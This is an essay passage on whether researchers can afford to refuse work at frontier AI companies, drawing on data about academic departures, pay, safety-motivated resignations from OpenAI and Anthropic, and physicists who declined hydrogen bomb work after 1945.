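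Universities could hardly close the pay gap for leading AI researchers. Paying 100 of them an extra $1.5 million each would cost $150 million a year, and professors in other fields, such as history and chemistry, would question why they were excluded. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that universities should not try to compete on pay.

The $160,000 that a university would pay Hanna, the invented researcher, is well above the academic average but well below the highest academic salaries. She would probably need a regular faculty post to get it, since temporary research posts pay much less.

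### Which academics leave

Companies tend to hire academics whose work other researchers cite. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and treated the institution named on most of a researcher's papers in a given year as her employer. Of the 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years, 4,751 (8%) moved from academia to industry. A quarter of the researchers who left one of the five highest-ranked universities for another employer went to industry.

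In any given year, researchers who had published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to move than those who had not. The difference shrank to 19% once Jurowetzki and colleagues accounted for citations, number of papers and professional connections, so much of it seems to reflect the prominence of people in deep learning. A researcher at the top of the year's citation ranking was 78% more likely to move than one at the bottom. Among researchers with equal citations, those with more papers were less likely to move. People also tended to move early in their careers.

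Jurowetzki and colleagues studied how leaving affects a researcher's influence by matching each person who left with someone who stayed, worked in the same field and had similar numbers of papers and citations. Those who left rose about five percentile points in the citation ranking compared with their matches. The advantage started at about eight points and shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it disappeared after about a decade.

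This method can follow only researchers who keep publishing. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved between universities, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Frontier companies keep much of their research secret, so their employees may be especially likely to be missing from a study based on papers. The citation advantage therefore describes only researchers whose employers still let them publish.

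A researcher's chance of returning to a university may get worse the longer she stays at a company. If she used to write four papers a year and now writes 1.4, she will have written seven after five years, while former colleagues who still write four a year will have written 20. Hiring committees may forgive the smaller number if she helped to build a famous model, but they cannot easily judge work that her employer keeps secret.

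### Professors at frontier companies

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, 149 of them took jobs in industry and 62 left to found start-ups. The departures were concentrated in the top-ranked computer science departments.

Gofman and Jin found that departments which lost AI professors later produced fewer entrepreneurs. At a 2019 workshop, Jin said that these departures had grown exponentially since 2010 and would reduce the number of future AI start-ups (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020, *Measurement in AI Policy*). An opponent of superintelligence might not mind having fewer AI start-ups, but Gofman and Jin's finding suggests that professors affect what their students do years later. If professors influence whether students found companies,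 they may also influence students' attitudes to dangerous work.

The Atlantic's rough count in 2026 found more than 80 current or former professors at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, they came from mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics as well as computer science. Gofman and Jin's 149 professors joined companies of every kind over 15 years, so 80 at only four companies is a lot. But the two counts are not directly comparable, because The Atlantic's covers more subjects and apparently includes people who still hold university posts.

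Several well-known academics joined these companies in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* lists departures reported by The Information, including Bo Li's move from the University of Illinois to Meta in July. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) adds that the economist Anton Korinek and Jelani Nelson, who led computer science at Berkeley, joined Anthropic. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman went to OpenAI, according to *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review. Academics have begun to joke about how many of their colleagues are announcing a move to Anthropic.

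Some of these people have not given up their university posts. The table shows what four academics arranged.

| Academic | University | Company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | Leave |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | Anthropic | Leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta | Unclear whether he will still teach |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Anthropic | Leave, then full departure |

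A professor on leave at a company is unusually well placed to refuse work she comes to think is dangerous, because her university keeps her post open, normally for a year or two. During that time she can return to a secure job, which she couldn't count on if she had resigned from the university.

Leave may be the first stage of a departure. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) describes how Levinstein, a philosopher with a permanent post at Illinois, was on leave at Anthropic before deciding to stay. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there too. He said that once he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to return to working with graduate students on very limited equipment. He made this prediction while watching his own department lose people, and it is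 too early to know whether he is right.

Joint appointments let a professor work for a company without leaving the university. Yann LeCun kept a position at New York University while he ran Meta's AI research. Many leading companies allowed such arrangements before ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025), but professors disagree about whether joint appointments have since become rarer. In the payroll data, the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share is probably higher, since the data leave out most consulting work.

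### Returning to a university

Some researchers return to universities from industry. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, then returned. Jurowetzki and colleagues found a steady flow of researchers from industry into academia, although more moved the other way. Akcigit and colleagues report that about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry five years later, so as many as three in ten may have returned. Most of these moves happened before companies were offering today's pay and computing power, and the records do not show whether people returned because they missed teaching, had moral objections or had some other reason.

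Gonzalez describes an ideal cycle in which academics learn from working in industry and bring that knowledge back to their students, but he doubts that it will last. If the cycle worked, time at a frontier company would be useful training for an independent critic.

Someone who wants to return also needs universities to have money to hire her. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting more than half the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American computer science research. Harvard paused hiring the same year. Congress later rejected most of the proposed cut, and the foundation is paying for a $457 million computing facility, according to BCG (2026). Still, a department unsure of its future grants may hesitate to offer permanent jobs.

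### Fewer good posts for people who refuse

A researcher needs a stronger objection to refuse a company job when the university alternative is worse. Suppose the best academic post Hanna could get, now or later, paid $100,000 a year instead of $160,000. Her lifetime resources would be about $7.2 million if she stayed at the company until all her shares had vested, and $2.8 million if she left today. The logarithm in the refusal rule would rise from 0.65 to 0.93, so she would refuse only if she minded the job enough to give up 61% of the resources it would bring her, compared with 48% before. That increase of 0.28 is twice the Swiss premium, so a $60,000 drop in the academic salary could cancel out a fair amount of stigma.

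But departures do not necessarily leave fewer posts for people who refuse. Every professor who resigns frees a post, and 张 reports that academics who stayed are worried about vacancies. Departments may therefore be short of suitable people, and one that has just lost its deep learning specialist might gladly hire an engineer from Anthropic, especially one willing to take a large pay cut.

Academic posts were also scarce long before companies began competing for AI professors. A professor who supervises 15 doctoral students over a career needs only one successor, and the other 14 have to find work elsewhere unless the field grows. Even in 2011, most new AI PhDs left academia. Universities therefore never had room for every scientist with moral objections to working for a company.

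University jobs seem to have become less attractive to many AI researchers. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the company's data, computing power and budget to do safety research on frontier models. These departures also threaten some of the research that universities can still do. Before Koyejo joined Meta, one of his doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who leads Berkeley's computing college, warns that losing such people to companies with closed models will weaken open AI in the West. A researcher who refuses to work on frontier models may depend on open models for her own work.

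Some people turn the companies down anyway. One New York University academic told Fortune that he had received many offers from industry but put his university commitments first because he thought responsible AI required good teaching. He was motivated by that commitment rather than by disapproval of the companies, so his reason makes R negative in the refusal rule.

### Independent senior researchers

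Professional disapproval has to come from people whose opinion researchers value, and many of those people now work for the companies. Paul Berg, the biologist who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering, thought that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public early on to decide how to regulate a new technology. He warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". Jurowetzki and colleagues apply his warning to AI.

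Companies recruit the most cited researchers from the top university departments, and these researchers' disapproval would probably carry the most weight. Companies have also begun to hire people who study AI's effects on society. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who work on AI and jobs, and some observers worry about the independence of such research. People outside Anthropic have more reason to doubt an economist's conclusions if she works there than if she works at Stanford, even though she might reach the same conclusions at either.

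Doctoral supervisors also influence what their students think is normal. A supervisor on leave at OpenAI is unlikely to tell his student that working there is shameful, and he may help her get a job there. If he had stayed at the university and disapproved of the company, she would have had to consider his opinion, and perhaps its effect on his letter of recommendation. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects students' choices. A professor's move could also spread ethical concerns within a company, since one with strong ethical views may influence more of its engineers there than he could from a campus.

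Few professors have left compared with the number who remain. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 18,000 AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021. If industry employed two thirds of the total, academia had around 9,000, including some students. The Atlantic's 80 professors equal about 1% of them. According to 爱范儿, researchers under 40 left universities at about six times the rate of those over 40. Universities therefore still have plenty of senior people who could express disapproval, even if they have lost some of the most famous.

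Those people also have better protection than company employees. Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious reasons, so a professor who has it can criticise powerful companies without risking her salary. Yoshua Bengio, who asked safety researchers to leave the frontier companies, is a professor at the University of Montreal. By contrast, Jurowetzki and colleagues write that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a co-lead of its AI ethics team, after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Nearly 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, including 2,695 Google employees.

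Tenure protects a professor's salary but not her research budget. She may depend on a company for grants, computing time, access to models or jobs for her students, and the company can withdraw these if she criticizes it. These ties also bring money and equipment into universities, and without them some academics might have left academia. In 2017–2021, academic AI researchers received 7.6% of their earnings from second jobs in industry, up from 6.3% in the preceding period. That is probably too little to keep most professors from criticizing the industry, but a few receive far more than the average.

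Some employees speak out too. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) introduces a report on a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies who publicly clash with their executives and influence policy. They can do so partly because the companies need them. Their criticism also draws on knowledge that few professors have, because they see what the newest models do before anyone outside the companies.

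In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026), two academics at Stanford and the University of Texas, see the difference in knowledge between company and university researchers as a danger. They note that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of about three days' work for every day a typical researcher works. They fear that as their colleagues leave, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A professor who has never seen the latest systems can still tell her students that building them is wrong, but they may take her less seriously than someone who has just worked on them.

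## Where people go when they leave frontier companies

Most researchers who leave a frontier company keep working in AI, usually at a competitor or a start-up. The smaller number who left over safety or ethics have gone in more varied directions. Some now audit the companies or write about them, and some joined another frontier company.

### Moves to competitors

The best figures are for Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data firm. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. Some of the others went to Microsoft and new start-ups. Zeki tracks 20,900 people at ten companies through public information, so it may well miss people who stopped working and never updated their online profiles.

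About 50 researchers and engineers also moved from OpenAI to its competitors Anthropic and Meta within a year, according to 钟. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in a 2025 report that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025).

Moral objections to building AI seem to explain few of these moves. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons: large cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind's tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, may also have driven away people who joined to do open research.

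Ethics can still influence which competitor a researcher chooses. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly among the things top researchers weigh. Brandom's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (2026) reports that Anthropic continues to draw alignment researchers away from OpenAI, citing Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. One would expect this if researchers disapproved of particular companies but not of the whole field.

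The companies have also had little trouble replacing the people they lose. In Zeki's data, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026, but DeepMind was still growing. The new hires may not have the same skills as the people who left, and a company could still struggle to replace a few key specialists.

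Anthropic's low rate of departures may not last. In August 2026 its researchers had been there for a median of only 0.8 years, mostly because the company had hired so many people, according to figures from the firm People in AI that 宁 cites. Nearly three quarters of them had joined in the previous 12 months. Many had not yet had time to become disillusioned, or to acquire enough shares to leave comfortably.

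### Start-ups that lead back to large companies

Some of the best-known leavers start their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to launch Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round of his London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Founders have more control over the research than employees do, but they also have to satisfy investors who have paid for rapid progress in AI.

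Start-up staff often return to the large companies. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report that three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, then valued at $12 billion, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. In July another co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned and said the role was damaging her health. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Axios reports that the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's start-up, left for Meta.

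A large company can also hire a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up. It makes personal offers to the founders and key staff, then pays the start-up a fee to license its technology. 宁 counts at least six such deals in a little over two years, together worth more than $40 billion. In one, Google paid the chatbot company Character.AI $2.7 billion and rehired its two founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

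Employees who stay behind can do badly. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. After Microsoft hired almost the whole team of another start-up, Inflection, ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing, according to a venture capital firm's analysis. A researcher who joins a start-up to avoid working for a frontier company may therefore end up with either an offer from one or worthless shares.

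### People who left over safety or ethics

In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (经叔, 2026) summarises the interviews for Chinese readers. Some interviewees feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. The table covers four of the eight and two other people who left in the same period.

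| Person | Left | What came next | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic | Inside access as an employee |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, which he later left too | Inside access until he left Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded AVERI, an independent auditing organisation | Whatever companies agree to show auditors |
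| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group | Mainly public versions |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Planned to write poetry | Public versions |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | No plan beyond resigning and speaking out | Public versions |

Leike and Wu had both worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Leike, who led it with Sutskever, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2024) also reports that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power and other resources it had promised, and disbanded it within a year of creating it. Both men could continue their research at Anthropic with a frontier company's pay and equipment, so they probably gave up little by objecting to OpenAI.

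Wu came to think that OpenAI and Anthropic justified the same race differently. In his account, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks but portrayed its competitors as so irresponsible that it had to stay ahead of them.

Brundage and Kokotajlo built new jobs around the concerns that made them leave. Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, wants AVERI to check companies' decision-making, tests and safeguards because he does not think they should assess themselves. An auditor needs the companies' cooperation, so criticising them too harshly could be risky. Kokotajlo's forecasting depends on them less because it requires little computing power. He also kept the OpenAI shares he had been prepared to lose, so he could afford to start a nonprofit more easily than he had expected.

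Others turned to writing, at least at first. Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in February 2026, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves" (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). He gave no specific reason in his resignation letter, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* covers both departures). In October, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model releases, explained in The Atlantic why he had left. He wanted frontier companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

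Coxon seems to have had the least idea of what he would do next. He told New York Magazine that his first step was not wanting to take part, his second was resigning and his third was probably telling people, but that he had no idea what the fourth would be.

People who leave can also lose their sense of belonging. One interviewee compared leaving to giving up citizenship, and Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nothing and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying had been a way to cope with feeling powerless, since an employee can at least watch the company train the next model. Someone frightened of AI may find it harder to give up feeling close to events than to give up some pay.

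### Pay and posts outside the companies

A nonprofit or government institute has no shares to offer, so it cannot replace most of a senior researcher's pay. A junior software engineer at Anthropic earns a salary of about $250,000 and options worth $125,000 a year, according to 新智元. The median package for a senior engineer there is $562,000. A nonprofit that matched the junior engineer's salary would replace two thirds of her pay. At OpenAI, where stock makes up most of the pay, matching an employee's salary would replace less than half.

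The outside job could still make refusal much easier if it lasted. Suppose a nonprofit offered Hanna, the invented researcher, $300,000 a year, nearly twice what a university would pay her. If she could count on that salary for the rest of her career, whether she left today or after her shares had vested, the logarithm in the refusal rule would fall from 0.65 to 0.36. She would then refuse the company job if she minded it enough to give up 30% of the resources it would bring her, down from 48%.

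Most nonprofits cannot promise anything like that, because they depend on grants that run for a few years. If Hanna's nonprofit job lasted 39 months and she then had to take the university post, the logarithm would fall only to 0.55. The nonprofit would then help her as much as a single gift of $455,000. A donor who wants to help people leave could therefore do more by guaranteeing a modest salary for decades than by paying a high one for three years.

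Nonprofits would also lack the money to hire many people at once. If 1% of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data wanted to move to nonprofits, at $300,000 each per year, the nonprofits would need about $63 million a year. Redwood Research's $36 million grant, which Stan describes, would cover less than seven months of that. Philanthropists could easily afford the $63 million if the large sums expected from AI shares arrive, but new organisations would still have to find managers, offices and useful projects for about 200 people.

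People who worry about AI also join frontier companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he had worked since 2019 and led research on the potential impact of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the character of its model Claude. Such moves free posts outside the companies but also take away some of the people best able to build organisations for leavers to join.

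### Fellowships, grants and savings

Few funds, if any, specifically support people who leave frontier companies on moral grounds, but they can apply for other funding. OpenAI has launched a fellowship for outside safety researchers, whose priorities include overseeing AI agents and preventing serious misuse. Google, Microsoft and Meta also fund external research through fellowships, grants or residencies (THE Journal, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, 2026). Some programmes also provide computing power, which leavers may need as much as money.

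Much of this money comes from the companies that a refuser has just rejected. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropists, support the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has made two rounds of grants for independent research. A researcher who resigned quietly could probably accept such a grant without much embarrassment, but one who had publicly called the companies reckless would look inconsistent accepting one, and might reasonably doubt that the companies would want to fund her.

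Savings are a more dependable source of support for long-serving employees. In OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, more than 600 employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares, an average of roughly $11 million each. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to 宁. A recent graduate nine months into a job usually has no comparable savings.

### What a person who refuses can expect

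Nobody in the table appears to have been unable to find work or shut out by employers. Leike criticised OpenAI in public and Anthropic still hired him. But a company has a reason to welcome a critic of its competitor, so his case does not show how employers would treat someone who condemned them all. Some applicants seem to think their public opinions affect their chances of being hired. 新智元 repeats an online story about a candidate who deleted every post in favour of open-source AI before Anthropic's culture interview and got a job paying $1 million a year. Nobody has confirmed the story, and it concerns a disagreement over policy rather than a moral refusal.

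The public record also leaves out most of the people who left quietly. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. Only a few of the 14 or so who had left explained why in public. Journalists rarely interview people who resigned without a statement and then spent a year looking for work, or people who left with several million dollars and did not want attention. Their absence could make refusal look either easier or harder than it is.

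A senior researcher with vested shares and a public reputation can probably expect a comfortable life after refusing, and interesting work if donors support it. She will earn much less, though, and will usually lose inside access to frontier models. A junior researcher should still find a well-paid job in ordinary software or another branch of AI, but she may not find a post in safety research, and she lacks both the savings to wait for one and the reputation to create her own. Hanna's position is much closer to the junior researcher's than to Brundage's.

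## Physicists who declined nuclear weapons work after 1945

Physicists faced a similar decision in the 1940s and 1950s, when governments wanted them to build atomic bombs and then hydrogen bombs. Nearly all of the best-known people who declined stayed in science, and some soon ran large laboratories. The table includes two who refused during the war, Joseph Rotblat and Franco Rasetti, and one mathematician, Norbert Wiener.

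| Person | What he declined | What he did next | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | Left the American bomb project, 1944 | Nuclear physics in Liverpool, then medical physics in London | Suspicion of spying; late scientific honours |
| Robert Wilson | All work that needed a security clearance | Directed laboratories at Cornell and Fermilab | None known |
| Leo Szilard | Left nuclear physics after the war | Biology at Chicago | None for leaving |
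| Norbert Wiener | Helping with military research, 1947 | Stayed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | None to his career |
| Franco Rasetti | The British-Canadian bomb project, 1943 | Physics and fossils in Quebec and Baltimore | None known |
| Hans Bethe | The hydrogen bomb, early 1950 | Stayed at Cornell, then joined the project | None |
| Pyotr Kapitza | The Soviet bomb project, 1945 | Research at his country house | Lost his institute |

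### Joseph Rotblat's two departures

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, spent less than a year at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* gives three reasons why he left in December 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Talks with Niels Bohr had convinced Rotblat that an arms race would follow. By late 1944 it was also apparent that the Germans had given up on building a bomb.

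Rotblat's account of his departure, published 40 years later, is probably too simple. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated", though no less noble. According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), his own papers are inconsistent with parts of the story. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, also saw "very obvious advantages" in having him back at his employer, Liverpool University, since nobody then in England had more experience with cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator.

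U.S. Army intelligence compiled a dossier that called Rotblat a Soviet agent, and a trunk of his notes and scientific papers disappeared during his journey home. The United States kept him out until 1951, according to *Rotblat, Joseph 1908–2005*.

In Liverpool, though, Rotblat did well. He took on much of the planning for a more powerful accelerator and won a very large government grant for it. *Joseph Rotblat* (Finney, 2007) describes how he talked to steelmakers about casting a bigger magnet, which raised the planned energy from 250 to 400 million electron volts.

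Rotblat gave up more when he left nuclear physics. After Hiroshima was bombed and he learned that the Nazis had murdered his wife, he decided to use his knowledge to help people directly. In 1949 he applied for the physics chair at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, where German bombs had destroyed the physics department. He started there in 1950, four years before the Liverpool accelerator was ready. The hospital's endowment paid for some of the research, and the college bought a smaller accelerator that never worked for long without problems. A foundation grant supported his colleague Patricia Lindop, who studied how radiation affected a colony of 30,000 mice.

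Chadwick had tried to stop Rotblat from taking the hospital post by warning that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, but would never get in if he took the job. The society elected him in 1995, when he was 86, after another physicist took up his case. The delay seems to have been a penalty for changing fields rather than for objecting to bombs. He probably gave up few research opportunities (R in the refusal rule) when he left Los Alamos, because Liverpool had a cyclotron he could use, but he gave up many more when he left Liverpool.

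### Robert Wilson and government money

Robert Wilson led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked at Los Alamos. He stayed until the end of the war but afterwards refused any work that required a security clearance, according to Atomic Archive's *Robert Wilson (1914 - 2000)*. His refusal covered other work involving secret information as well as nuclear weapons.

In 1947 Wilson became director of Cornell University's Laboratory of Nuclear Studies, where he and his colleagues built four increasingly powerful accelerators. In 1967 he left to create Fermilab, near Chicago. McDaniel and Silverman (2001), in *Robert Rathbun Wilson*, call him the driving force behind two of the country's four world-class laboratories for high-energy physics. The equipment he worked with there was probably at least as interesting as anything a weapons laboratory could have given him.

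But Wilson accepted government money, including military money. The US Navy's research office supported the Cornell laboratory, and Fermilab depended on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made America's nuclear weapons. According to Fermilab, when a senator asked what the laboratory would contribute to national defence, Wilson said it had nothing directly to do with defending the country "except to make it worth defending". The government was willing to fund open research by someone who would not do secret work.

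### Szilard, Wiener and Rasetti

Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, took up biology after the war. At the University of Chicago he and Aaron Novick invented the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate. He is a doubtful example of refusal because he may have had little weapons research to turn down. Groves had distrusted him for years and did not want him in the laboratories that continued the work.

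Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, refused when a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime report that could help with guided missiles. The Atlantic published his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He also wrote that he would not publish future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists. MIT kept him as a professor even though it depended heavily on military contracts. The Rockefeller Foundation supported his research with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and he later received the National Medal of Science. Refusing was easier for him because he had a permanent post and needed little equipment.

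Franco Rasetti, one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, declined to join the British-Canadian bomb project in 1943 and stayed at Laval University in Quebec. He moved to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 1947 and went on teaching physics, but its uses had disgusted him, and he spent more and more of his time on fossils. He became an authority on trilobites, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave him a medal for that work. He kept a professor's salary throughout, and no employer forced him out of physics.

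### Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb

The theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank from 35 senior staff in 1945 to eight in 1946, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the laboratory. Conscience explains only part of this decline. The war was over, universities wanted their professors back, and the town had a housing shortage and few paved streets. The division had recovered to 22 full-time theorists by the end of 1949.

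By then the physicist Edward Teller was pressing for a hydrogen bomb, an idea he had worked on since 1942. It would use an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and could be about a thousand times as powerful. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and on 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would try to develop a hydrogen bomb.

Teller called on physicists to return to the laboratories. On a tour of universities, he was shocked by what he called the "icyness" of younger colleagues. Many of them did not want to deal with secrecy, loyalty checks, the FBI and politicians, and some were troubled by the morality of the bomb. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Fermi, the first man he had approached, said he hoped the bomb would not work and refused to take part.

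*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes the reports that the Los Alamos director, Norris Bradbury, sent to Washington that March. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come as things stood, but might if the university's president, James Conant, indicated that it was appropriate. Bradbury blamed the "absence of enthusiasm" in men like J. Robert Oppenheimer and Bethe, and in others whom they influenced. Teller agreed that a word from Conant or Oppenheimer could greatly help or hurt recruitment. These accounts are good evidence that the opinions of respected colleagues affect who takes a job, because they come from the two people who were trying to fill the posts.

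Respected colleagues could also persuade people to join. John Wheeler of Princeton was on leave in Europe and did not want to go to Los Alamos. He went after Bohr asked him, over breakfast in Copenhagen, whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb.

John Wheeler found so few theorists at Los Alamos that in 1951 he set up a second group at Princeton, Project Matterhorn, telling a colleague that he would take the work to the men because they would not come to it. He wrote to Feynman, his former student, that he saw at least a 40% chance of war by September and that Feynman would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman, who had been planning a year in Brazil, declined.

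Kenneth Ford, a graduate student who followed Wheeler into the hydrogen bomb project, could name only three senior physicists who joined full-time: Wheeler, Teller and Lothar Nordheim. According to the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015), Ford's explanation was that older physicists felt they had done their part in the war, cared more about teaching and research, or thought the bomb unimportant or odious. Los Alamos relied instead on its existing staff, part-time consultants and recent graduates. A 1952 photograph of most of the Matterhorn bomb group shows only two people over 30.

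### How much the refusals delayed the bomb

The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, less than three years after Truman's announcement. It exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT and destroyed the Pacific island it stood on.

In the summer of 1950, Teller and Wheeler reported that theoretical analysis was a major bottleneck because of "the shortage of the right men" in physics. Los Alamos was hiring several hundred people, but Teller said a dozen good ones could be worth as much as the rest of the 400.

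Bethe disagreed, testifying at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that more people could not have sped up the project between January 1950 and early 1951 (Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The existing design was turning out not to work, and nobody could have planned the discovery that led to a working one. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using the atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel instead of just heating it, which removed many technical obstacles.

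Neither Teller nor Bethe was neutral, since Teller wanted the government to build a second weapons laboratory and Bethe was defending a friend accused of obstructing the project. With more theorists, the project might have abandoned the bad design or found the good one sooner, so the refusals may have delayed it by some months. Once the idea existed, though, a small and mostly young team turned it into a working device in only about 20 months.

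Some of the reluctant physicists also helped. Despite his first answer, Fermi went to Los Alamos in 1950 and worked with Ulam on calculations that indicated the fusion reaction in the original design would die out. Fermi would have been happy if that had ended the matter, but Teller concluded from the calculations that he needed a new approach.

### Why Bethe changed his mind

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War. In February 1950 he told Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and unwise for national security, and that he would take no part in discussions about it. He added that a war might change his decision.

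That month he and eleven other physicists, including Victor Weisskopf and Samuel Allison, issued a statement at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York. They called the bomb a means of exterminating whole populations and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first. They did not promise to stay away from the work or ask anyone else to.

Public opinion was shifting toward the physicists' position. At the end of January, 48% of Americans supported building the bomb first and 45% did not, but by March 68% wanted the government to seek international control before building it. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations to produce the weapon anyway. The AEC restricted what its scientists could say publicly about the weapon, and its officials supervised the burning of 3,000 copies of an issue of *Scientific American* containing an article by Bethe.

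War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and five months later China sent in a huge number of troops. Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to advise the hydrogen bomb project. Bethe said he mainly wanted to show that the bomb would not work. After Teller and Ulam found a design that probably would, he helped develop it and spent part of 1952 at Los Alamos.

Money does not seem to have influenced him, and nobody had punished him for refusing. He had a professorship at Cornell, and he had objected to one weapon rather than to all military work. His private moral objection, M in the refusal rule, shrank because he had come to fear a world in which only the Soviet Union had the bomb, though he still disliked it.

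### Refusing as a group

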